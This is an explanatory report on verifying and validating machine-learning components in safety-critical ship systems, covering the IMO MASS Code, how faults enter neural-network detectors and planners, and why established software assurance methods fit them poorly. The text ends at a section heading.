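# Verifying and validating machine-learning components in safety-critical ship systems

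## Learned software on ships, and what verification and validation mean

In machine learning, engineers make software by fitting a general mathematical model to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules for it. On ships, such software helps detect other craft in camera, radar or lidar (laser-ranging) data, plan evasive manoeuvres, and monitor engines and fuel use. A *learned component* is a part of a ship system, usually a neural network, whose behaviour comes from parameters fitted to data this way. If a wrong output could contribute to a collision, someone has to show that the component is fit for the job before it is used. Engineers divide that work into verification and validation.

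The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, officially defines "verification" and "validation" for autonomous ships in its *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which took effect on 1 July 2026. The code applies to cargo ships that can, to varying degrees, operate without human interaction. It is not yet mandatory. IMO aims to adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032, according to The National Law Review's *The IMO Adopts the First Global Code for Autonomous Ships*.

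### What is in service and what is on trial

Machine learning is already used at sea for tasks such as identifying nearby objects with cameras or other sensors, planning routes and monitoring gas consumption, according to *Maritime Machine Learning Systems* by Bureau Veritas, a French classification society. Classification societies set technical rules for ships and survey them. There is less public evidence that machine learning is used to monitor machinery. Bureau Veritas' guidance note NI692, *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025), mentions predicting engine failures from sensor data only as something a learned system could do. The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan* (2026) describes a Japanese shore centre that monitors ships' equipment for abnormalities, but the description would also fit a system that uses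 fixed alarm limits instead of machine learning.

Japan has ships with autonomous navigation systems in commercial service. On 5 December 2025 its transport ministry, MLIT, issued its first inspection certificate for such a ship, the passenger ferry Olympia Dream Seto. The system detects other ships, plans a route that avoids collision and grounding, and moves the rudder, according to MLIT's *我が国で初めて「自動運航船」の船舶検査に合格！* (2025). The container ship Genbu followed on 30 January 2026, on a coastal route between Kobe and Tokyo. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives its size as 5,689 gross tons and 134.9 metres. Two more cargo ships passed inspection in March, according to The Nippon Foundation (2026), which funds the project behind all four ships.

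Publicity for the project calls these ships fully autonomous. Mynavi News' *新造定期内航コンテナ船「げんぶ」、世界初・自動運転レベル4相当での商用運航を開始* (2026) rates Genbu as equivalent to Level 4, a grade borrowed from road vehicles that means no human needs to intervene within set areas and conditions. The ministry describes the ferry more modestly. Its crew stay aboard at all times, handle the radio, and watch for the lights and shapes that other vessels display. The ferry had to pass two inspections. According to the shipping company NYK (2026), the second gave permission to sail without the *developers* on board.

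In South Korea, Avikus, a firm in the HD Hyundai shipbuilding group, supplies a navigation support system that HD Hyundai fits to its new ships as standard. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* describes Avikus's next step, a planned study of when a 325,000-tonne ore carrier could leave its bridge unmanned on ocean passages with little traffic. Samsung Heavy Industries is supplying what the partners call an AI-based navigation system for a trial on an Evergreen ship, but the trial is meant to measure fuel savings, according to MarineLink's *MoU Signed to Verify Emissions Reduction Through AI-Based Voyage Optimization* (2026).

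Outsiders can't easily tell how much of this uses trained networks. News reports mention sensors and route planners without distinguishing the learned parts from the hand-written ones, and a collision-avoidance planner can be entirely hand-written.

### How a neural network gets its behaviour

A neural network turns input numbers into an answer through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. For example, the pixel values of a camera image pass through layers of nodes to produce a box around part of the image, with the label "fishing vessel" and a confidence score. A typical node multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum. The weights make up most of the network's *parameters*. Engineers do not set these individually, and ResNet50, the image network in one of Bureau Veritas's worked examples, has roughly 25 million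 of them.

Training sets them. In *supervised* learning, people first label a large number of examples. The training software runs an image through the network, compares the output with the label and computes a *loss*, a number that grows with the error. It then calculates, for every parameter, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter a little in the direction that lowers it. Put compactly, training looks for parameters θ that make this average small:

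(1/n) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Here x_i is one of n training images, y_i is its label, f_θ is the network with parameters θ, and L is the loss. Bureau Veritas's examples include a set of 50,000 labelled images and a training run of up to 50 passes in batches of 32. If 40,000 of the images were used for training, there would be 1,250 parameter adjustments per pass and at most 62,500 in all. Information about ships, rights of way and safety enters this procedure only through the examples, the loss and whatever the engineers built into the network's structure.

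A collision-avoidance planner can instead be trained by *reinforcement learning*, which uses trial and error rather than labels. The network controls a simulated ship in traffic. It receives a reward for progress along the route and a penalty for passing too close to another vessel, and training adjusts its parameters to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

Developers hold back some of their data from training. They use one part, the *validation data*, to choose between versions of the network, for instance a larger and a smaller one. They do not rely on the training data for this choice because a network can fit its training examples closely and still do badly on new ones, which is called overfitting. They keep another part, the *test data*, until the end, to estimate how well the chosen version does on examples that played no part in making it. This requires separate data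 because the version that scores best of many on one data set tends to score higher there than it would on new data. Even a test score obtained this way is an average over one collection of data, and how well it predicts performance at sea depends on how closely that collection resembles the waters where the ship will sail.

Once a version has passed, its developers usually freeze it, so its parameters stay fixed in service and change only with a new release. An alternative is continuous learning, in which a model keeps updating itself from new data. Bureau Veritas lists this as a separate learning approach. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input, apart from small rounding differences between processors and any randomness its designers added deliberately. Engineers can therefore reproduce a wrong answer if they have kept the input, but predicting one is harder because no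 two camera frames of the same boat are identical.

### A coaster in traffic

An example is a coaster, a small cargo ship of 3,000 gross tons, that trades between the ports of two neighbouring countries with an officer on the bridge. It has two learned components, a detector and a planner. The detector turns camera images into a list of vessels with their types, and conventional software adds radar data to get each vessel's position, course and speed. The planner uses that list to compute a change of course or speed, which the autopilot carries out.

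The planner has to follow the COLREGs, the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. IMO makes no exception for autonomous ships. When the courses of two power-driven vessels cross and there is a risk of collision, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. So if a motor vessel approaches from the coaster's port side, the coaster should normally hold its course and speed. But if the approaching vessel is engaged in fishing, the coaster must keep clear. A fishing vessel signals this with lights at night and black shapes in its rigging by day.

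Suppose the detector labels a boat hauling its nets as an ordinary motor vessel. The planner correctly applies the rule for motor vessels, and the coaster holds its course towards the boat, whose skipper expects it to turn. The regulations also rely on hearing, but most present systems cannot yet evaluate sound signals or calls on VHF radio, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). This is consistent with the Japanese ferry, where the crew still handled the radio and watched for lights and shapes.

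Each system on the coaster also has limits. IMO uses *operational design domain* (ODD) for the conditions in which a particular system can operate as intended, including internal conditions such as a failed sensor. The *operational envelope* is wider and describes the capabilities and limitations of the whole ship. In one of Bureau Veritas's worked examples, the ODD requires visibility of more than two nautical miles. If the coaster's detector had the same limit, fog that cut visibility to one mile would put the detector outside its ODD. The ship would still be inside its envelope, in what IMO calls a *degraded state*, if the envelope allowed it to go on by radar, at lower speed and with the officer keeping the look-out.

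Now the radar fails as well. The coaster can no longer stay within its envelope and has to enter a *fallback state*, which its designers must have defined in advance. It might stop, or anchor where the water is shallow enough. Neither is safe everywhere in coastal traffic, so IMO calls for more than one independent fallback state where the risk assessment shows a need. If the ship cannot maintain any of them, contingency plans apply.

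### Verification, validation, fault and failure

IMO defines *verification* as testing and evaluation to prove that a ship and its systems meet the technical requirements at a particular stage of development. *Validation* is testing and evaluation to prove that they are effective, dependable and safe in real operation, and that they satisfy the requirements in normal, abnormal and adverse conditions.

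Suppose the coaster's specification requires its detector to find and correctly label 95 per cent of vessels within two miles. An engineer verifies this by running the detector on suitable test images and counting the vessels it labels correctly. But the remaining 5 per cent could be almost entirely boats hauling nets. The detector would then meet its requirement, yet the coaster would be unsafe on a coast where people fish. Validation has to reveal this problem, and it can do so only by assessing the detector, the planner and the real traffic together.

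IMO uses the two terms slightly inconsistently. Its chapter on system design calls for "testing and validation" to ensure compliance with design specifications, which is closer to verification under IMO's definitions.

The definitions of fault and failure were developed for parts that break. A *fault* is an abnormal condition that can cause an item to fail, and a *failure* is the loss of the item's ability to perform its specified function. If a camera lens cracks, the crack is the fault, and the failure occurs when the detector can no longer pick out vessels. The mislabelled fishing boat does not fit these definitions well, because the hardware is sound, the code runs as written, and the network never had the ability to label that boat correctly. A better term is *learned fault*, meaning a wrong input-output behaviour that a component acquired in training, from its data, its objective or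 its training procedure. Whether a learned fault leads to a failure in IMO's sense depends on what function was specified. If the specification did not require the detector to recognise boats engaged in fishing, mislabelling one is not a failure.

IMO defines *systematic failure* broadly, as an event that results from inadequate work processes at any stage of a system's life. Safety engineers commonly use the term more specifically, to mean a failure that comes from how a system was specified, designed or built, and that recurs whenever the same conditions recur. By contrast, a camera that corrodes and stops working is a random hardware failure, and a spare camera is a good remedy. The more specific sense suits learned components, because every sister ship with the same frozen detector will make the same mistake on the same image, and so will a second copy of the network on board. IMO uses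 a separate term, *systemic failure*, for problems that arise from a system's structure, such as unforeseen interactions between its parts. A planner that treated every label as certain, however low the detector's confidence, might be an example.

Machine-learning developers use "validation" in a different sense. Bureau Veritas's glossary defines it as evaluating a model to compare configurations and select the best one. In one of its worked examples, a developer changes the training settings "based on validation results" and then picks the final model. Another lists accuracy scores of 0.92 for training, 0.905 for testing and 0.918 for validation. A surveyor who knew only IMO's definition could take the 0.918 as evidence of performance at sea, but under the glossary's definition it would be a score that helped to select the model. Later in the same document, "machine learning system validation"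 means showing that the system performs as expected under real-world conditions, which is close to IMO's sense.

The terms for operating limits also differ between sources. Bureau Veritas applies "operational envelope" and "fallback state" to the machine-learning system, while IMO applies them to the ship. Under Bureau Veritas's usage, the coaster's detector could be in its fallback state while the ship sails normally under its officer. A safety document that draws on both sources has to state each time whether it means the system's envelope or the ship's.

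### Who approves what

The flag state, the country that registers the ship, decides whether the coaster may sail as an autonomous ship. Its maritime authority, called "the Administration" in IMO's texts, issues the safety certificate after a survey or delegates this to an organisation it recognises, usually a classification society. The certificate is for the ship, and the Code does not provide separate certificates for the detector or the planner, although IMO's approval process deals with individual systems in its verification and validation step.

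Classification societies also give approvals in their own name, which vary in scope. The Norwegian-based society DNV has given Avikus's system type approval, which covers a product. The Japanese society ClassNK has granted Genbu the notation "AUTO-Nav2(All)", which identifies a ship with an autonomous navigation system that ClassNK has approved, according to MarineLink's *ClassNK Awards Autonomous Notation to Domestic Container Ship* (2026). Classification is formally separate from the state's inspection, but Mynavi News describes it as a practical condition for insurance and bank loans. Genbu obtained ClassNK's certification on 26 January 2026, passed the state inspection on 28 January and entered service on 30 January.

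The manufacturer does not approve the system, but it usually holds most of the evidence, including the training data, the rejected versions and the test results. IMO calls the party that must present this evidence to the Administration the *submitter*, and does not specify whether it is the owner, the shipyard or the manufacturer. Bureau Veritas divides the work between a *provider*, who develops the system and evaluates the model, and a *deployer*, who adapts, operates and supervises it. The deployer must also validate the system under real conditions. If the coaster's owner is the deployer, it must show that the detector is safe at sea, even though it probably knows the least about how the detector was made.

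The company that operates the ship must extend its safety management system to the autonomous functions. A human master remains responsible for the ship in every mode of operation, with the means to intervene when necessary.

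## How faults enter a neural network and why testing misses them

The coaster's detector acquired its error about the fishing boat at some point during development. *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms* (Porres, Azimi and colleagues, 2021) says that ship navigation software that uses machine learning may contain faults introduced by the learning process. The paper gives no example from a ship, but it cites an aviation study which found that collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft broke several logical requirements. Software engineers have catalogued such faults in other fields, and most of the causes they describe could also affect ship systems.

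### The 2019 catalogue and later studies

*Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2019) identifies 375 faults of 92 types, based on 1,059 forum questions, bug reports and code changes from Stack Overflow and GitHub and on interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners. The largest group concerns training, including the quality of the data, the loss function and the training settings. The other groups cover the network's structure, the format of its inputs, the use of graphics processors and calls to programming libraries.

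The written sources and the interviews turned up quite different faults. Forum posts and code changes contained many mismatched arrays of numbers, which often stop a program. "Not enough training data" came up 14 times in the interviews and never in the written sources, while wrong labels came up 12 times in the interviews and once in the written sources. Humbatova and colleagues suggest this is because developers can't usually solve a training problem by posting a question about it. If so, public bug records undercount the faults that matter most for a ship's detector.

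More recent work has mostly extended the study of faults in code. *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems* (2025) lists 34 symptoms and 28 root causes for bugs in the frameworks that spread a network's work over many processors. Researchers also test fault-finding tools on collections of "real" faults, but these collections are less reliable than they seem. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) examined 305 faults from five collections. They checked whether the faulty code, the fix and the training data matched the original report, and whether the data was realistic. Only 47 faults passed. The researchers had to leave out a collection of 14 data sets with real errors because it had no corrected versions.

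The faults in *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), for example, include seven wrong training settings and five wrong activation functions (the fixed non-linear functions in a network's nodes), in small networks for tasks such as sorting pictures of clothing. Finding these faults does not show that a tool can also find a mislabelled image of a fishing boat.

### Missing and mislabelled data

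The simplest learned fault comes from something the training data lacks. *Neptune-X* (2025) describes a set of 11,900 maritime images in which ships make up 72 per cent of the labelled objects and floating objects 1.5 per cent. Rain appears in 4.3 per cent of the images and night in 2.5 per cent. The data set in *Enhancing Maritime Object Detection in Real-Time with RT-DETR and Data Augmentation* (2025) has three classes, motor boat, sailing boat and seamark, and its training set contains 199 real photographs and 3,582 synthetic ones. A detector with those classes has no correct answer for a kayak. It may also be poor at detecting that a kayak is something new. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a classifier learns only the features it needs to tell its training classes apart, and this detector does not need to recognise a paddle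 to do that.

Better data can close some of these gaps. *WUTDet* (2026) presents on the order of 100,000 images recorded from a vessel in harbours, at anchorages and under way. They were taken by day and night, in glare, fog and rain, and include many small and distant ships. All are visible-light images, so the set does not cover infrared cameras.

Faults in labels are harder to see. An annotator may draw a box badly, choose the wrong class or leave a craft out. Some developers reduce hand labelling by matching pictures with AIS, the radio system through which ships broadcast their identity and position. *Fusing Monocular RGB Images with AIS Data* (2025) describes this method and reports that an object detector often found more vessels in a picture than AIS showed. Some vessels may not have been transmitting, or the detector may have made errors. Kayaks rarely carry AIS, so if a developer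 used AIS matches as the only labels, a kayak next to a tanker would stay unlabelled. The loss would count a correct detection of the kayak as a false alarm, and training would push the network towards ignoring kayaks.

Data can also deteriorate once the ship is in service. In *Most maritime AI failures will be data failures, not algorithmic*, Korupoju (2026) draws on his work as a surveyor at the Indian Register of Shipping to argue that sensors routinely drift and AIS signals routinely drop out, and that a learned system keeps producing plausible output without any obvious fault condition. This is an opinion article and gives no count of incidents. Data and algorithmic failures are also harder to separate than the title suggests. A detector trained only on images from well-calibrated cameras already has a training gap, which a drifting camera exposes.

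### An objective that stands in for safety

The loss or reward function defines good performance during training, and it usually measures something simpler than what the engineers care about. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed a developer who had needed a more balanced loss function because the existing one produced a network that predicted one class very well and the others badly.

For a collision-avoidance planner, the obvious stand-ins for safety are two quantities that navigators already use. DCPA is the distance at the closest point of approach, and TCPA is the time until that point, if both ships keep their course and speed. If r is the other ship's position relative to one's own and v is its relative velocity, then:

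TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|

Suppose the coaster meets another motor vessel head-on at a distance of four nautical miles, with both making 10 knots. The TCPA is 12 minutes and the DCPA is zero. If the coaster turns 20 degrees to either side, the DCPA rises to about 0.7 miles (treating the turn as instantaneous), so a reward that depends only on DCPA scores the two turns equally. But the COLREGs require both ships to turn to starboard. If the other vessel does so, also by 20 degrees, the DCPA returns to zero if the coaster turned to port, but rises to 1.4 miles if it turned to starboard. If simulated traffic always kept its course during training, the planner would never have encountered this outcome.

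Such stand-ins are common. Porres and colleagues reviewed 132 articles on ship navigation algorithms from 2010 to 2020 and found that 82 per cent defined safety by DCPA or TCPA, while only 48 per cent designed their algorithms to comply with the COLREGs. Most of these algorithms used optimisation rather than learning, so the practice did not begin with neural networks.

### Features that accompany the target

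A network may also get the right answer for a bad reason. The National Academies cite a system that distinguished bears from dogs by relying on snow in the background. This worked because the pictures of bears tended to contain snow.

A similar pairing exists in ship images. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) merges four public sources with a newly collected class of uncrewed craft. In the merged set, recreational speedboats carry that label only in pictures taken from a vessel, because the annotators of the shore-camera footage labelled small boats only as generic small craft. A network could therefore learn to use the low horizon as evidence for "speedboat", and the set has no labelled speedboats seen from the shore that would reveal the fault. On the coaster, where every picture is taken on board, such a network would tend to label other small boats as speedboats.

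Suppose a developer trains two detectors on these images, starting from different random parameters. One comes to rely on hull shape and the other on viewpoint. Every speedboat in the test set has both features, so the two detectors can score the same, and validation data from the same sources then gives the developer no basis for choosing between them. Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that the data and the score do not determine which of many networks training will produce. The developer can tell the two detectors apart only by testing them on images in which the two features conflict.

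Chance also complicates the search for other faults. Jahangirova and colleagues ran each faulty program and its repaired version 20 times. When the symptom was poor performance, they counted the fault as reproduced only if every repaired run performed at least as well as every faulty run. A developer who trains a network once before a change and once after it has much weaker evidence that the change helped.

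### Bugs in training code and losses in compression

Some learned faults begin with an ordinary programming mistake. A developer told Humbatova and colleagues about image data that entered the network with its colour channels in the wrong position. The developer called this "a silent bug" because the program ran anyway. Jahangirova and colleagues describe a network that predicted zero whenever the true value was negative, because its last layer used a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. In a planner that outputs a rudder angle, with port as negative, the same mistake would prevent any turn to port. Collision avoidance calls mostly for turns to starboard, so testing a short list of standard encounters might not reveal the mistake.

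Mistakes with large effects tend to be easy to notice. In another of their cases, a scaling error kept a digit-recognition network at 10 per cent accuracy, and correcting it raised accuracy to 95 per cent. A mistake that lowers accuracy by two percentage points, or does so only at night, looks like the ordinary imperfection of a learned component.

The last way faults can enter is through conversion after training. Developers generally train networks in floating-point arithmetic, often on large processors, but the computer on board may be small. To make the network fit, engineers can round its parameters to 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values. If the parameters range from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are about 0.008 apart. Each rounding error is tiny, but a network adds up a great many of them. If the system reports only objects above 0.50 confidence, it will almost certainly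 still report a tanker that the original network detected at 0.98, but a distant kayak detected at 0.51 may drop to 0.49 and be left off the list sent to the planner.

There is little published evidence of how often this happens on ships. The closest comparison is *Ekka* (2026), which classifies 70 reported problems in software that runs trained language models. In 43.8 per cent of them, the output still looked valid while scores on standard tests fell. Numerical precision was one of four groups of causes. These are counts of complaints about a very different kind of network, so they can't be used to estimate rates at sea. They do suggest testing the converted network on the hardware that will go aboard, since the network tested on the developer's own machine is slightly different.

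### Fault or functional insufficiency?

IMO's definition of a fault as an "abnormal condition" fits some of the cases above, such as the rudder planner that cannot turn to port, which contains a mistake an engineer could point to. It fits a detector that misses kayaks because its training images had almost none no better than it fit the mislabelled fishing boat. The detector works exactly as trained, and any abnormality is in the input.

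The car industry met the same problem and addressed it in a separate standard. Its main standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions and assumes that the intended function is safe. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added ISO 21448 for hazards in systems that are free of such malfunctions. That standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), attributes these hazards to *functional insufficiencies*, which are inadequacies in either the specification or the system's performance. ISO (2022) notes in the introduction that the causes, such as an inability to perceive the environment correctly, are particularly relevant to machine learning. A *triggering condition* is anything in the situation that turns an insufficiency into hazardous behaviour.

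If the specification for the coaster's detector omits kayaks, that is an insufficiency of specification. If the specification requires the detector to find kayaks and it misses them against a low sun, that is a performance insufficiency, and the low sun is the triggering condition. This vocabulary describes the problem much better than "abnormal condition" does, but it does not settle what counts as a fault. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but keeps the two separate because they need different countermeasures. Jahangirova and colleagues combine the two ideas, saying that a deep-learning fault exists when a component is functionally insufficient and the root cause is a human error in developing or training it. Under that definition, whether the detector is faulty depends on whether failing to photograph kayaks was an error.

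The term "learned fault" avoids the question of blame, but it is narrower than ISO's "functional insufficiency" in that it excludes limitations that don't come from training. An example is a camera whose resolution is too low to make out a kayak at two miles.

The wording matters in practice under the MASS Code because a manufacturer could argue that provisions on tolerating faults and failures do not cover a network that works as trained. The Code also calls for risk assessment to identify hazards from software, and the missed kayak clearly belongs in that assessment. IMO defines a hazard as a situation with the potential to threaten life, health, property or the environment, so a hazard does not require a fault.

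### How an average hides a kayak

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 objects, of which 100 are kayaks, and the developer measures *recall*, the share of objects that the detector finds.

| Objects | Number | Recall | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayaks | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| Everything else | 9,900 | 99.4% | 9,841 |
| All | 10,000 | 99.0% | 9,901 |

The detector misses four kayaks in ten, but its overall recall is still 99.0 per cent. If it missed all of them, overall recall would fall only to 98.4 per cent, and it would still meet a requirement of 98 per cent. If rare objects make up a share p of the set, overall recall is p times the recall on rare objects plus (1 − p) times the recall on the rest. Kayaks make up 1 per cent of the set, so the recall on kayaks can change the overall recall by at most one percentage point.

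Training also minimises an average error, so it tends to produce the same result. According to the National Academies, statistical learning achieves a low overall error rate by trading worse performance on rare cases for better performance on common ones, and the error rate rises when the rare cases become more common. If the coaster moved to a holiday coast where one object in five was a kayak, the same network's recall would drop from the 99.0 per cent in the table to 91.5 per cent.

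Real data sets can be more lopsided than this example. In *When appearance and motion disagree*, uncrewed craft make up 300 of the 71,501 labelled objects, or 0.4 per cent. Reporting recall separately for each class is the natural remedy, but its usefulness depends on how the classes are defined and how many objects each contains. That data set groups kayaks with generic and miscellaneous small boats, so a class-by-class table would not show how well the detector finds kayaks. If a test set has ten kayaks and the detector finds six, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 26 to 88 per cent.

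The test set may also be too similar to the training set. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), which covers finding ships in satellite pictures, warns that naively cutting large scenes into tiles puts neighbouring tiles in both the training and test data. Video from a ship's camera carries the same risk. If a developer splits individual frames between the two sets at random, the test set will contain a kayak that also appears in a training frame from a fraction of a second earlier. Detecting that kayak is very weak evidence that the network can detect one it was not trained on.

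### Why careful testers still miss faults

In conventional software, a reviewer can hope to find the line that causes a wrong output. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2019) points out that a neural network may have hundreds of millions of weights and that source-code review does not apply to it. No single weight makes the network miss a kayak, so a tester cannot trace the fault to one place.

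Testers also cannot try every possible image. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels consists of about 1.2 million numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has nearly three million digits. Almost all of them are noise that no camera will ever produce, but no one has a formula for identifying the ones that a camera might capture off a busy coast. Testers instead assume that a network that is right on two similar images will be right on those in between. The National Academies say that safety depends on this kind of smoothness, and that some machine-learning algorithms have inherent difficulty providing it.

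Conditions also occur in combination. If eight conditions that affect a camera, such as the type of craft, its distance, the sea state and the direction of the sun, are each divided into five levels, there are 390,625 combinations. Ten pictures of each would make 3.9 million, nearly 40 times the size of WUTDet. Ordinary collections have no pictures of most combinations. If the 618 floating objects in *Neptune-X* were spread evenly over its images, about 15 would appear at night. *Neptune-X* has no category for fog at night, because each image counts towards only one condition of weather or light. Catalogues of faults give little guidance on which combinations to try first. *TopoMap* (2025) reports that none of the earlier studies of deep-learning faults tried to describe the inputs that trigger them.

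A tester who has the right picture or encounter still needs to know the right answer. Software engineers call the source of that answer a *test oracle*. For a detector, the oracle is usually a person who labels the picture, and who may be unable to tell a kayak from a log at two miles. For a planner, several manoeuvres may be acceptable. A simulator can show whether two ships collided, but the COLREGs also require action in ample time and with regard to good seamanship, and experienced officers can disagree about both. The problem also affects the libraries that developers build on. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) concludes that no universal oracle for silent bugs is feasible, because what counts as correct depends on the function, the data and the context.

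Finally, a repair can cause new faults. To fix the kayak fault, the developer would add pictures of kayaks and train again, which shifts parameters that the network also uses to detect other objects. Suppose recall on kayaks rises from 60 to 90 per cent and recall on the rest slips from 99.4 to 99.0. The new detector finds 30 more kayaks and misses about 40 other objects that the old one found. Whether it is safer depends on what those 40 are, and the developer has to repeat the whole test to find out. One person whom Humbatova and colleagues interviewed said that adding pictures to a data set sometimes helps and sometimes does damage.

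### Hand-written code hides faults too

Comparing learned components with perfect software would be unfair. Porres and colleagues call programming notoriously complex and note that a defect-free program requires either special construction methods or extensive verification and validation. They also conjecture that learned planners could outperform existing hand-designed ones, because no one has written a complete formal specification of the COLREGs. They do not test this conjecture, but it is reasonable.

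Faults can also enter hand-written software by several of the routes described above. If an engineer chooses DCPA as the measure of safety in a hand-written optimiser, it will rate the port turn just as highly. The specification for any kind of software can omit kayaks. A hand-written radar filter that suppresses small echoes as reflections from waves may miss a kayak, just as a neural-network detector may, and its testers also lack an oracle.

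The two faults differ in how they are stored and how they arose. Someone chose the filter's threshold, probably for a reason they could give. An engineer can find it, lower it and predict with some confidence that more small echoes, and more waves, will get through. The network learned to treat the horizon as a sign of a speedboat without anyone choosing that rule, and an engineer can't reduce its reliance on the horizon by editing a value. Changes to very large hand-written programs also have unexpected effects, so the difference there is one of degree, though still considerable.

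The coaster has both kinds of software, and their faults can combine. If the hand-written code that merges camera and radar data discards small echoes that the camera does not confirm, any kayaks the detector misses will be left off the planner's list even when the radar has picked them up.

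## Where established software assurance stops working

Most industries check safety-critical software in broadly the same way. The common reference is IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) for *functional safety*, the part of overall safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. It applies to such systems in any industry, according to BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. Engineers still work to the second edition, IEC (2010).

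### How engineers assure critical software now

Suppose the coaster has a hand-written function that limits its rudder angle, because a large angle at full speed could heel the ship enough to shift its cargo. Engineers identify that hazard, estimate how likely and how harmful it is, and choose to cap the angle as a safeguard. They write the cap as a requirement, for instance that the command must never exceed 10 degrees at speeds over 12 knots. Then they write the code, test it against the requirement, monitor it in service and document the work for certification. The National Academies list these as the basic steps for most safety-critical applications.

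The size of the risk sets a *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function in continuous use, SIL 1 means fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 means fewer than one in 100 million. Engineers can estimate such rates for relays and sensors from failure records. Code does not wear out and its failures are systematic, so for software the SIL determines which development methods engineers should use. Tables in IEC 61508 grade each method at each level, from "highly recommended" to "not recommended".

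One of these methods is *requirements tracing*, which links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers also read the code, and in the rudder limiter they can find the line that contains the number 10. *Structural coverage* measures how much of the code the tests have run. Statement coverage counts the instructions run, and branch coverage counts both outcomes of every decision. The strictest common measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The 2010 edition highly recommends full statement coverage from SIL 2, full branch coverage from SIL 3 and full MC/DC at SIL 4.

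The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) sets minimum requirements for on-board computer systems in its Unified Requirement E22, whose 2023 revision applies to ships contracted for construction from July 2024. E22 groups systems by the danger a failure would pose. A failure in Category I endangers nobody, one in Category II could eventually become dangerous, and one in Category III could be dangerous immediately. For Categories II and III, suppliers must run a quality system for their software, demonstrate the system to a surveyor and control later changes. E22 excludes the navigation equipment required by SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, so it may cover an engine monitor more clearly than a collision-avoidance planner. For electronic navigation, IMO issued a non-mandatory guideline in 2015, MSC.1/Circ.1512, on software quality assurance and human-centred design,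 which covers quality throughout the software's life and testing by its users.

### The argument behind the practice

None of these methods shows directly that a program is safe. They support an argument that rests on five premises:

1. Engineers can state the requirements completely.
2. Each piece of code traces to a requirement.
3. Structural coverage shows that the tests are thorough.
4. A disciplined process removes systematic faults.
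5. An approved version stays as approved.

If all five conditions hold, a surveyor can conclude that the software does what it should, and nothing else, until someone changes it. The conditions hold only roughly for hand-written code, whose specification can also omit objects such as kayaks, and they hold much less well for learned components.

### Complete requirements

The coaster's developers can write "the detector shall find kayaks", but they cannot make that requirement precise enough for a programmer to implement, because they would have to define which patterns of pixels are kayaks. The National Academies describe the same difficulty in defining what a car looks like in an image. They conclude that data effectively specifies what a learned component should do, and that this specification will always be incomplete because nobody can collect every possible input.

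ISO and IEC reach a similar conclusion in a joint technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards publishes unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). They write that in machine learning, the choice of training data and loss function replaces a formal specification, which leaves no individual statements to trace. Their example is a car that must detect every pedestrian, where someone writing the requirement would have to think of including a person in a wheelchair.

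As a counterexample, they cite some existing standards for detecting people, which specify the task by requiring a certain number of pixels or measurements to return a value within a tolerance. This could suit a guarded zone in a factory, where anything of a certain size can count as a person. It would help less with a ship's detector, which has to tell a kayak from a wave of about the same size.

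The difficulty is mostly with recognition. Engineers can test an ordinary requirement such as "Pass at least half a mile from any vessel on the list", whether or not the planner is a neural network.

### Tracing code to requirements

The code that multiplies weights by pixel values runs the same way for a tanker and a kayak, so it traces to every requirement on the detector at once. The weights don't separate neatly by requirement either. In conventional safety work, engineers usually design safeguards that don't interfere with each other, so they can check each one separately. According to TR 5469, developers can't do this with training data, because images added to reduce one risk also affect how the network handles others.

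Developers can instead trace hazards to data. ISO and IEC suggest four checks, which for the coaster's kayak hazard would be roughly these:

- The data includes kayaks at all.
- The test data covers the situations that make kayaks hard to see, such as low sun or a swell that hides half the hull.
- It contains enough varied pictures of each situation.
- The detector gives the same answer when a picture changes in ways that a person would consider irrelevant.

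This discipline is useful, but three of the four checks concern the data, and only the last concerns the network's behaviour. A link from a hazard to a set of training pictures shows only that the developer supplied the examples. ISO and IEC warn that even a well-designed data set does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour.

Hazard analysis has a similar gap. Engineers often draw a *fault tree*, which traces an accident back through its causes to basic events such as a blown fuse. Nico Jungbauer, of the naval electronics firm TKMS ATLAS ELEKTRONIK, argues that this method fails for a perception network because nobody can define the basic events beneath "AI error". He proposes using explanation methods to find specific weaknesses, for example by checking whether a network recognises a ship from its hull or from the texture of the water. This would make the tree more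 informative, but ISO and IEC caution that an explanation can be clear and coherent yet inaccurate or incomplete, so engineers would have to test each weakness found this way before relying on the finding.

### What structural coverage measures

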